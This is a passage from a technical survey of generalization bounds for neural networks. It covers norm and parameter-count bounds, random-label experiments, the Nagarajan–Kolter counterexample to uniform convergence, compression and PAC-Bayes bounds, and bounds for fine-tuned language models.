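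The same limits also improve bounds based on counting parameters. The matrices with n entries and spectral norm at most s have a net of radius η in spectral norm with at most (1 + 2s/η)^n members. Replacing each of the L matrices by the nearest member of its net changes the output by at most Lηs^(L−1). With a single net of radius 0.001 for the functions, the resulting bound requires only 450,000 examples.

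| Network with ten layers | Examples, norm bound | Examples, parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| width 100, rotations, spectral norms 1 | 38 billion | 450,000 |
| width 100, doubled rotations, spectral norms 2 | 4 × 10^16 | 760,000 |
| width 100, spectral norms at most 1, every b_i at most 1 | 5.1 million | 450,000 |
| width 10,000, spectral norms at most 1, every b_i at most 1 | 9.8 million | 4.0 billion |

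Doubling all ten spectral norms multiplies their product by 1,024 and the number of examples the norm bound requires by about a million. If the margins also grow by a factor of 1,024, the bound returns to its old value. A parameter-counting bound depends on the product only through its logarithm, so it hardly changes.

In the last two rows, b_i could be the distance from a reference matrix, so they describe networks that training moves only a little. Under these limits the norm bound needs fewer examples than the parameter count once the width exceeds about 400. More generally, suppose that b_i/s_i equals β in every layer. Up to constants and logarithms, the norm bound wins if

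β · R s₁⋯s_L/γ < W/L.

For rotations β equals W, so the norm bound loses even when all spectral norms are 1.

### The product of the layer norms

The main weakness of the bound is the product s₁⋯s_L, which can grow exponentially with depth. No bound in terms of spectral norms alone can avoid it. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky show that ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r have Rademacher complexity of at least order rR/√m when the inputs have length R, because these networks include linear functions with slope up to r. The lower bound does not include the factors b_i/s_i, so it does not show whether they are necessary.

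Other norms can make the product much larger or smaller. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) considers an earlier bound that multiplies Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). For matrices of rank r whose nonzero singular values all equal 1, this bound requires on the order of r^L examples. For the example network with rotations, this is about 10^19 examples, even without constants.

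Noah Golowich, Alexander Rakhlin and Ohad Shamir proved a bound that uses the largest row sum of absolute weights in each layer and otherwise grows only like √L. Yang (2019), in *ECE543 Project Paper*, compares it with the spectral bound on two extreme kinds of matrix. A 100 × 100 matrix with a single column of ones has row sums of 1 and spectral norm 10, so each such layer contributes a factor 10 times smaller to the row-sum bound than to the spectral bound. A matrix with a single row of ones has a largest row sum of 100 and the same spectral norm, so its factor in the row-sum bound is 10 times larger.

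The product of the layers' norms can also be large when the network's output is small, because one layer may send large values only to units whose outgoing weights are close to zero. Theisen, Klusowski and colleagues (2019) avoid this in *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling* by sampling whole paths from an input to an output. The weight of a path is the product of the absolute weights along it, and V is the sum of the path weights. Dividing each path's weight by V gives a probability distribution on paths. They draw M paths from this distribution and build a new network from the number of times the paths use each connection.

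The root-mean-square error of the new network is at most V/√M times a factor that depends on how evenly the paths spread over the units, which is at most 91 for the example network. The number of paths again grows like 1/ε², and so does the entropy. Since V depends on the product of the matrices of absolute weights, it is often smaller than the product of their norms. However, taking absolute values removes all cancellation. Suppose every hidden matrix of the example network is orthogonal with entries ±0.1, and the output weights are also ±0.1. All spectral norms are then 1, but there are 10^20 paths of absolute weight 10^−10, so V is 10^10.

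Another approach, called loss augmentation, measures the hidden outputs on the training data. The product s₁⋯s_{i−1} bounds the length of the inputs to layer i, but their actual lengths are usually much smaller. Ledent and colleagues replace this product with the measured lengths, which often improves their bound substantially. The product for the remaining layers stays, because it bounds how much an error in layer i can grow by the output.

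### Between norms and parameter counts

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. For a linear network whose L weight matrices multiply to A, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is L times the sum of σ^(2/L) over the singular values σ of A. With ten layers, a singular value of 1 adds 10 to this minimum, and one of 0.01 still adds about 4. Penalising squared weights, a common practice in training, therefore pushes small singular values to zero in deep linear networks. Similar results are known for networks with activations under specific conditions.

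Ledent and colleagues use such low ranks in a cover. They split each weight matrix at a threshold into a part with the large singular values and a part with the small ones. The first part has low rank and therefore few parameters, so they cover it by counting parameters. The second part has a small norm, and they cover it by sampling. Let S^p be the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values, for some p between 0 and 2. With the best threshold, the entropy of one layer of width W, for inputs of length 1, is of order

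W (S/ε)^(2p/(p+2)),

up to logarithms. As p goes to 0, S^p approaches the rank r and the entropy becomes Wr, the parameter count of a matrix of rank r. At p = 2 the entropy is WS/ε, the geometric mean of the parameter count W² and the norm bound S²/ε².

In the bound for a whole network, the number of examples depends on the product of spectral norms to the power 2p/(p+2), compared with power 2 in the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. For ten layers of spectral norm 2, this factor is about a million in the older bound, while in the newer one it is 102 for p = 1, 16 for p = ½ and 1 for p = 0. The theorem holds for all values of p at once, even if p differs between layers, so we can choose the values after training. A larger p captures matrices that have only approximately low rank, but it raises the power of the product and that of the width, which appears as W at p = 0 and as W^(4/3)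 at p = 1.

At p = 0, the number of examples is of order L²Wr instead of L²W². If the hidden matrices of the example network had rank 5, the number would fall from about 900,000 to about 91,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier bound for low-rank layers, by Andrea Pinto, Akshay Rangamani and Tomaso Poggio, contains a constant raised to the power L. Ledent and colleagues estimate that this constant is at least 11, which gives a factor of at least about 2.6 × 10^10 for ten layers.

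The improvement requires low-rank weight matrices, while most research on trained networks finds low rank in the layers' outputs. Ledent and colleagues also report that smaller networks do not always have low-rank weights, and that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively.

### Depth when the function itself has bounded norm

Multiplying every layer of a ReLU network by 2 multiplies its function by 2^L, so part of the exponential growth in these bounds comes from the functions themselves being larger. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, separate this effect from that of applying the ReLU repeatedly. Their class 𝓑₁ consists of the functions w·x + b with bounded w and b. The class 𝓑_L consists of all sums Σ v_jρ(f_j) with f_j in 𝓑_{L−1} and Σ|v_j| ≤ 1, and the limits of such sums. The number of terms is unlimited, so the networks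 can have any width. The norm of a function f at depth L is the smallest c for which f/c is in 𝓑_L. For any particular network, a sum over paths like V is an upper bound on the norm of the function it computes.

For ReLU networks with d inputs, the Rademacher complexity of 𝓑_L is at most a constant times √((L log 2 + log(d + 1))/m), where the constant depends on the size of the inputs and of the first-layer weights. With L = 10, d = 100 and m = 1,000,000 examples, the square root is 0.0034. The bound is proportional to the norm of the functions and does not depend on the width.

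In root-mean-square distance, under any distribution on the inputs, the entropy of 𝓑_L is at most of order (L + log d)/ε². The best lower bound, for distributions that spread over the whole domain, is of order

ε^(−2d/(d+3)),

with a constant that depends on d but not on L. For 100 inputs the exponent is 1.94, so the two bounds nearly agree on the dependence on ε. The lower bound comes entirely from networks with one hidden layer, and it leaves open whether the entropy has to grow with depth at all.

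For functions of one variable, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that every function in 𝓑_L on [−1, 1], for any depth L, is a function in 𝓑₂ multiplied by a constant of at most 2. They bound the total change in a function's slope plus terms for its values and slopes at the two ends. Applying a ReLU can add kinks, but it never increases this quantity, and neither do weighted sums with Σ|v_j| ≤ 1. The quantity is at most 2 for functions in 𝓑₁, so the total change in slope is at most 2 at every depth.

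The zigzags that Telgarsky used to show the benefits of depth have very large norms. Composing the triangle function with itself ten times gives a zigzag that changes slope at 1,023 interior points, and its norm is at least 1,047,552 at any depth. If we shrink the triangle to less than half its height, composing it with itself shrinks it further and produces no zigzag, so the oscillations depend on both the repeated ReLU and the amplification from layer to layer.

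When there are many inputs, the same limit holds along every line through the centre of the unit ball. If a cosine wave with ten full cycles along a diameter belongs to 𝓑_L, its height is at most about 0.0016, however large L is.

Weight decay does not penalize amplification in this way. Nakhleh and Nowak show that the norm of a depth-L network is at most (Q/L)^(L/2), where Q is the sum of its squared weights, if the first-layer weights satisfy the limits of 𝓑₁. In a ten-layer network, raising Q from 10 to 20 raises this bound from 1 to 32. Results showing an advantage of depth at a fixed sum of squared weights can therefore rely on amplification.

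With more than one input, depth does add some functions. A pyramid of the form ρ(a − |x₁ − c₁| − … − |x_d − c_d|) belongs to 𝓑₃ for suitable a and c, but no multiple of 𝓑₂ contains it. Nobody knows whether networks deeper than three layers add any further functions.

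## What these bounds say about trained networks

The calculations for the example network assumed a million training examples for 91,001 parameters. In practice the parameters often outnumber the examples. The image set CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and many networks trained on it have more than a million parameters. With P = 1,000,000 and m = 50,000, √(P/m) is about 4.5, already above the generalisation gap's maximum of 1. Including a logarithmic factor like the example network's log A = 46 under the square root raises the value to about 30, and the constants raise it further.

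Sharper constants would not bring these bounds below 1. The bound for a finite class of N functions is below 1 only if log N is less than 2m = 100,000, which allows about 2^144,000 functions. A million parameters have 2^1,000,000 possible settings even with one bit each.

### Networks that fit random labels

The conventional explanation for good test results was that the architecture, or a technique such as weight decay, kept the effective class of functions small. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing the labels of the training images with random ones, keeping the architectures and training settings the same. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so no network trained on them can do better than chance on new data. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or other explicit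 regularisation.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

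Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, and holds for every data distribution, must be at least 0.9 in both cases. Class-wide bounds for such networks would therefore be vacuous even with tighter proofs, because the largest gap in the class is close to 1.

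Regularisation changes little. Data augmentation and weight decay raised the Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.8% to 89.1%. With weight decay on, the Inception and fully connected networks still fitted the random labels, though AlexNet did not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why fitting random labels undermines the conventional account. If training could reach only simple functions, it would have failed to fit these labels, and both training and test error would have been high.

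The experiment leaves open the possibility that the same algorithm reaches a large set of functions on random labels and a much smaller set on real data, in which case a bound for the smaller set might be useful. Much of the theory after 2016 tried to describe that smaller set, for instance through the norms of the trained weights.

### Which measures track test error

A capacity measure can give a bound that is far too large and still rank networks correctly. In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to the same low training loss, varying settings such as width, depth, batch size and learning rate, and checked how well each of over 40 measures ranked them by generalisation gap. Measures of how far the weights can move before the training loss rises did best. Several norm-based measures ranked the networks in the wrong order more often than the right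 one, which *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) cites as a weakness of norm-based bounds. A follow-up by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues judged each measure by its performance on its worst family of experiments instead of its average performance, and by that standard none did better than chance.

Varying the number of training examples, m, is a simpler test, because any explanation of generalisation should predict that more data helps. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As m grew, the test error fell like m^(−0.43), but the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew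 at least like m^0.4. The resulting norm-based bounds grew like m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore divided the test error by 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by 4.8.

These networks trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Bounds based on parameter counts don't have this problem, since their numerators stay fixed while m grows. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan also checked whether the networks had unusually large margins only near their training data, which would have meant that the use of margins caused the growth. He found no strong evidence that they did.

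### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a learning problem in which no smaller class works, even one that contains only the functions training finds. The classifier is linear, so we can follow every step by hand.

Each input has two parts. The signal part has a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part z has D coordinates, with D much larger than m. They are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so the squared length of z is close to 32. The classifier outputs w₁ · (signal) + w₂ · z and predicts the sign. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, which gives

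w₁ = 2mu,  w₂ = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + y_m z_m.

We can now compute y times the output, which is positive when the prediction is right.

- On any input, the signal contributes 2mu · 2u = 4m/m = 4.
- On a new input, the noise is unrelated to w₂ and contributes a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(m/D). For D = 1,000m this is about 1, so the classifier is wrong on only about one new input in 25,000.
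- On a training input, w₂ contains the input's own noise vector. The noise part therefore contributes about 32, for a total of 36.
- On a training input whose noise has been reversed, from z to −z, the noise contributes about −32. The total is −28, and the classifier is wrong.

Let S be the training sample and S′ the sample we get by negating every noise vector in S. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ has the same distribution as S. The classifier learned from S is almost always right on new data, but it misclassifies every example in S′.

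A uniform convergence bound must hold for every function in the class on all samples outside an excluded set of total probability δ. Here it limits the gap between expected and empirical risk in both directions. To make the class as small as possible, Nagarajan and Kolter keep only the classifiers that training produces from the remaining samples. If δ is at most ¼, S and S′ each fall in the excluded set with probability at most ¼, so both remain with probability at least ½. Some sample S therefore exists for which S and S′ both remain, the classifier learned from S has expected risk below a tiny number η, and its empirical risk on S′ is 1. The bound must be at least 1 − η to cover this gap.

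Ignoring the bad samples does not solve the problem, because each classifier has a different bad sample. The ignored set must be the same for all classifiers and can contain only a fraction δ of all samples.

Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same behaviour in ReLU networks experimentally, but did not prove it. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and were labelled by sphere. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on m examples, with m between 4,000 and 65,000, and the test error fell like m^(−1/2). They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives a sample with the original distribution. The networks misclassified all of these points. The decision boundary mostly ran between the spheres, but around each training point it bulged far enough to include the nearest point of the other sphere.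 Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that trained deep networks in general have boundaries that are simple on a large scale, with fluctuations near the training data that add little to the error on new inputs.

### Replies to the construction

In the construction, the empirical risk is high and the expected risk is low. This gap is harmless, since a guarantee only needs to rule out an expected risk far above the empirical risk. A one-sided bound for the same classifiers could be as small as η, because none of them has an expected risk above η. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, but point out that existing proof techniques control both directions. They also show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their example. The essay *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* reports that later attempts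 at truly one-sided bounds have had little practical success.

Readers disagreed from the start about how far the result reaches. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), one referee called the results important, and another thought the title's claim was original but incorrect. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

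The most productive reply compares the classifier with a simpler one. Setting w₂ to zero leaves a classifier with only a few weights and an excellent bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this bound applies to a different classifier. But the two classifiers disagree on only about one new input in 25,000, so the expected risk of the original is at most that of the simpler one plus about 1/25,000. Jeffrey Negrea, Dziugaite and Daniel Roy developed this argument in "In Defense of Uniform Convergence" (2020). The original classifier does not belong to any fixed class with a good two-sided bound, but it is close to a classifier that does.

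### Bounds for individual networks

The union bound for N functions gives each function the same share δ/N of the failure probability. We can also give them unequal shares. Choose a probability distribution π on a countable class before seeing the data, and let f fail with probability at most δπ(f). The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ

R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ √((log(1/π(f)) + log(1/δ))/(2m)) for every f in the class.

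The distribution π is the prior, and a function with high prior probability gets a small bound. We can choose π by fixing a binary code for networks in which no codeword is a prefix of another. If the code describes f in C bits, we can take π(f) = 2^(−C), and log(1/π(f)) is 0.69C. This gives a compression bound. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, bounding the gap by 0.1 requires a description of at most about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes.

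Compression bounds distinguish the two networks in the random-label experiment. Anyone with the images and a network that fits all the labels can recover the labels. Random labels in ten classes carry 3.3 bits each, so a network that fits 50,000 of them needs a description of about 166,000 bits, and the bound on its gap is at least 1.07. A network trained on true labels has the same architecture but may have a much shorter description.

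PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to uncountable classes by making the predictor random. Let P be a prior distribution on networks and Q any distribution chosen after training. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average gap of networks drawn from Q is at most

√((KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ))/(2m)),

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. If P and Q add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the initial weights w₀ and the trained weights w, the divergence is |w − w₀|²/(2σ²). The number of parameters does not appear, but σ must be small enough that the noise does not spoil the predictions. The guarantee applies to the noisy network and not to the one that training produced.

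Neither method needs a cover. Rounding is the most similar of the earlier methods, since compression usually starts by rounding the weights to a few values. But a class-wide count counts all the rounded networks equally, while a code can give some of them shorter descriptions.

### From a substitute to the original network

Bazinet and colleagues bound the error rate of an unmodified network by training a simple substitute that has a good bound of its own. They count how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled examples that neither has seen, and use an exact binomial bound on the rate of disagreement. The original network's error rate is at most the substitute's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. The table gives the resulting bounds for a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, at 99% confidence.

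| Bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based bound | 3.1 × 10^8 % | 3.8 × 10^21 % |
| Compressed substitute | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes substitute | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Substitute trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Measured test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The substitute that uses the least theory, a network trained on a random subset of the data, gives the best results. It has an ordinary test-set bound because it has never seen the other examples. The compressed and PAC-Bayes substitutes also rely partly on unseen data. For CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained the compressed network on half of the training set. The bound uses only the other half, so they did not count those weights toward the compressed size. They then described the remaining adjustment in about 30 bytes. The adjustment barely improved the network, if at all, so most of the guarantee comes from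 testing on unseen data.

If the only aim is to certify one network, a test set gives a better bound. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, bounds the ResNet18's error rate by about 7.4%. The other bounds need a different justification, such as saving labelled data or showing which property of the network accounts for its low error.

### Language models

A language model has too many parameters for a useful bound based on counting the whole class of networks, but much of the training that adapts a model to a task changes it very little. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, after training on problems whose answers a program can check. The bound uses the description length of the change to the model rather than that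 of the whole model.

They first train a large adjustment by reinforcement learning. They then train a much smaller one to imitate it, and round its parameters to five levels. The bound depends only on the final adjustment, so the search for it can be as elaborate as they like. The random choice of words is a further difficulty, because each model has its own distribution of answers. Zhu and colleagues rewrite the choice as a fixed function of the model, the problem and some random noise whose distribution is the same for every model. The noise then plays the same role as the random choice of examples. If C is the length of the description in bits and the model answers each of m problems n times, its expected accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

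(1 + 1/√n) · √((C log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ))/(2m)).

With 456,285 mathematics problems and a description of 7,000 bits, the square root is about 0.07. This is close to the 7 to 8 points that the term subtracts from the guaranteed accuracy in three of Zhu and colleagues' four domains (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries). The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11% of the small model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51% above that of the untrained base model. The guarantee therefore shows that the model learned something that carries over to new problems.

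The compressed models keep 84 to 97% of the accuracy of the larger adjustment. A standard adjustment of the smallest possible rank gave vacuous bounds for the same model. The guarantee holds only for new problems from the training distribution, and it assumes the base model was fixed independently of the training problems. This assumption is hard to verify when the problems come from public collections that the base model may have seen. Zhu and colleagues also note that nobody has shown that the same compression works without a loss of accuracy for models hundreds of times larger.

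Bounds for a whole language model are much weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the parameter count with the number of features that a model uses from a learned dictionary, about 24,000 for GPT-2 Small. With 200,000 calibration examples, the bound on the loss is 14.8 bits. The measured loss is 7.4 bits, and guessing uniformly among all tokens gives 15.6 bits. With 32,000 examples the bound is 20.1 bits, which is vacuous. For the larger Gemma-2B the bound is 13.6 bits, compared with 18.0 for guessing.

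At the other extreme, one can leave the weights alone and choose only a prompt. Prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 form a finite class with log N = 216, so with 100 examples the uniform bound on the gap is about 1.04. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) tightens such bounds with more informative priors. If a prior π gives each token of the chosen prompt an average probability of 1/20, log(1/π) falls to 60 and the bound falls to 0.55. The prior must be chosen without using the data, and it tightens the bound only if it favours the prompts that work.

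### Pointwise dimension

A single network with real-valued weights has probability zero under any continuous prior, so log(1/π(f)) is infinite. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, use the probability of a ball around the network instead. If B(f, ε) is the set of functions within ε of f, the pointwise dimension of f at scale ε is log(1/π(B(f, ε))). For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every f in the class satisfies

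R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ C · (min over ε of [ε + √(log(1/π(B(f, ε)))/m)] + √(log(2 log(2m)/δ)/m))

for an absolute constant C. The form resembles the single-net bound, with the pointwise dimension in place of the entropy. A second theorem integrates over scales, as Dudley's method does.

Covering numbers give the worst case of the pointwise dimension. If π is uniform on a smallest ε-net, every ball B(f, ε) contains a point of the net, so the pointwise dimension is at most log 𝒩(ε) for every f. Conversely, the ε-balls around the points of a largest 2ε-packing are disjoint, so under any prior at least one of them has probability at most 1/M(2ε). The function at its center has pointwise dimension at least log M(2ε) ≥ log 𝒩(2ε). The theorem can improve on a covering bound only if the trained network lies in a region to which the prior gives more weight than in the worst case.

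For a deep network, Li and Xu replace one layer at a time. Changing a layer's weight matrix affects the output only through the values that the previous layer sends to it. If those values lie close to an r-dimensional subspace, only the part of the new matrix that acts on this subspace matters. A layer of width W then contributes about Wr to the bound instead of W², up to logarithms. The prior must be chosen before the subspace is known, so it has to spread over all subspaces. Li and Xu prove a covering bound for the set of subspaces, which adds about another Wr. They call the total over all layers the Riemannian dimension. They cover subspaces and ellipsoids, and use neither the slicing theorem nor activation patterns.

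The table shows the smallest and largest networks in each of their two experiments.

| Network and data | Parameters | VC-dimension bound | Riemannian dimension | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, narrowest, MNIST | 6.0 million | 9.3 × 10^8 | 6.4 × 10^7 | 2.1% |
| Fully connected, widest, MNIST | 115 million | 2.1 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^7 | 2.1% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | 6.7 × 10^7 | 8.8 × 10^6 | 7.5% |
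| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 2.7 × 10^9 | 2.6 × 10^6 | 5.8% |

The Riemannian dimension falls as the networks grow, whereas the VC bound rises. The gap also falls for the ResNets but shows no clear trend for the fully connected networks. In the widest of these, the last hidden layers have an effective rank of about 12 out of 4,096.

The values are still far too large for a guarantee. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, √(4.8 × 10^7/m) is 28, and the corresponding figure for ResNet-110 is 7.2. The Riemannian dimension exceeds the number of parameters in 12 of the 13 networks. Li and Xu choose the scale ε to minimise the bound, and when the other term is as large as 7, the best ε may exceed the whole range of the loss. This may be why the input layer of ResNet-110 has an effective rank of 0, although the network must use its input to classify images. The experiments treat the ResNets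 as fully connected and use products of spectral norms to estimate the sensitivity of later layers. Sharper estimates of that sensitivity would lower the figures.

The distance in the theorem depends on both the data distribution and the sample. To compute the dimension from the sample alone, Li and Xu assume that new inputs produce hidden values in nearly the same subspaces as the training inputs. They leave open how to verify this assumption.

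### What capacity theory is for

For some purposes, we want a worst-case guarantee. It holds even for a training method that nobody understands, and it gives useful sample sizes when the trained part of a model is small. With P = 1,000 trained parameters, m = 500,000 examples and log A = 50, √(P log A/m) is about 0.32. The same theory shows how much sharing weights in a convolutional layer, or setting most weights to zero, reduces the number of examples that suffices. On this view, the random-label experiments confirm that the class is very large, which the bounds already take into account, so they don't refute the bounds.

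On the other view, theory should explain why the networks people actually train generalise well. Nagarajan and Kolter say that a bound that explains this should be numerically small, vary with width and depth as the generalisation error does, apply to the network as trained, grow with the share of random labels, and shrink with more data as fast as the error does. They knew of no bound that met the first four conditions together, and they added the fifth because existing bounds failed it. Compression bounds can be small and respond to random labels, but they apply to a modified network. *The other paper that killed deep learning theory* concludes that the attempt to explain generalisation with such bounds has failed, and that almost a decade after the random-label experiments no adequate replacement exists.

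Andrew Gordon Wilson argues the opposite in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). On his account, a very flexible class is not a problem if the learner also prefers simple functions, and PAC-Bayes and compression bounds already describe this. Fitting both real and random labels is then unsurprising, because the preference matters only when a simple function fits the data.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. A compression bound shows that a network with a short description and a low training error will do well on new data. It doesn't show why gradient descent finds such networks or why they exist for real tasks, and the learning coefficient doesn't answer the question about tasks either. A small bound also isn't enough to explain why a network generalizes. The 17.4% bound for the ResNet18 came from testing another network on unseen images and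 counting how often the two networks disagreed, and it would be just as valid if the ResNet18 had learned in a completely different way.
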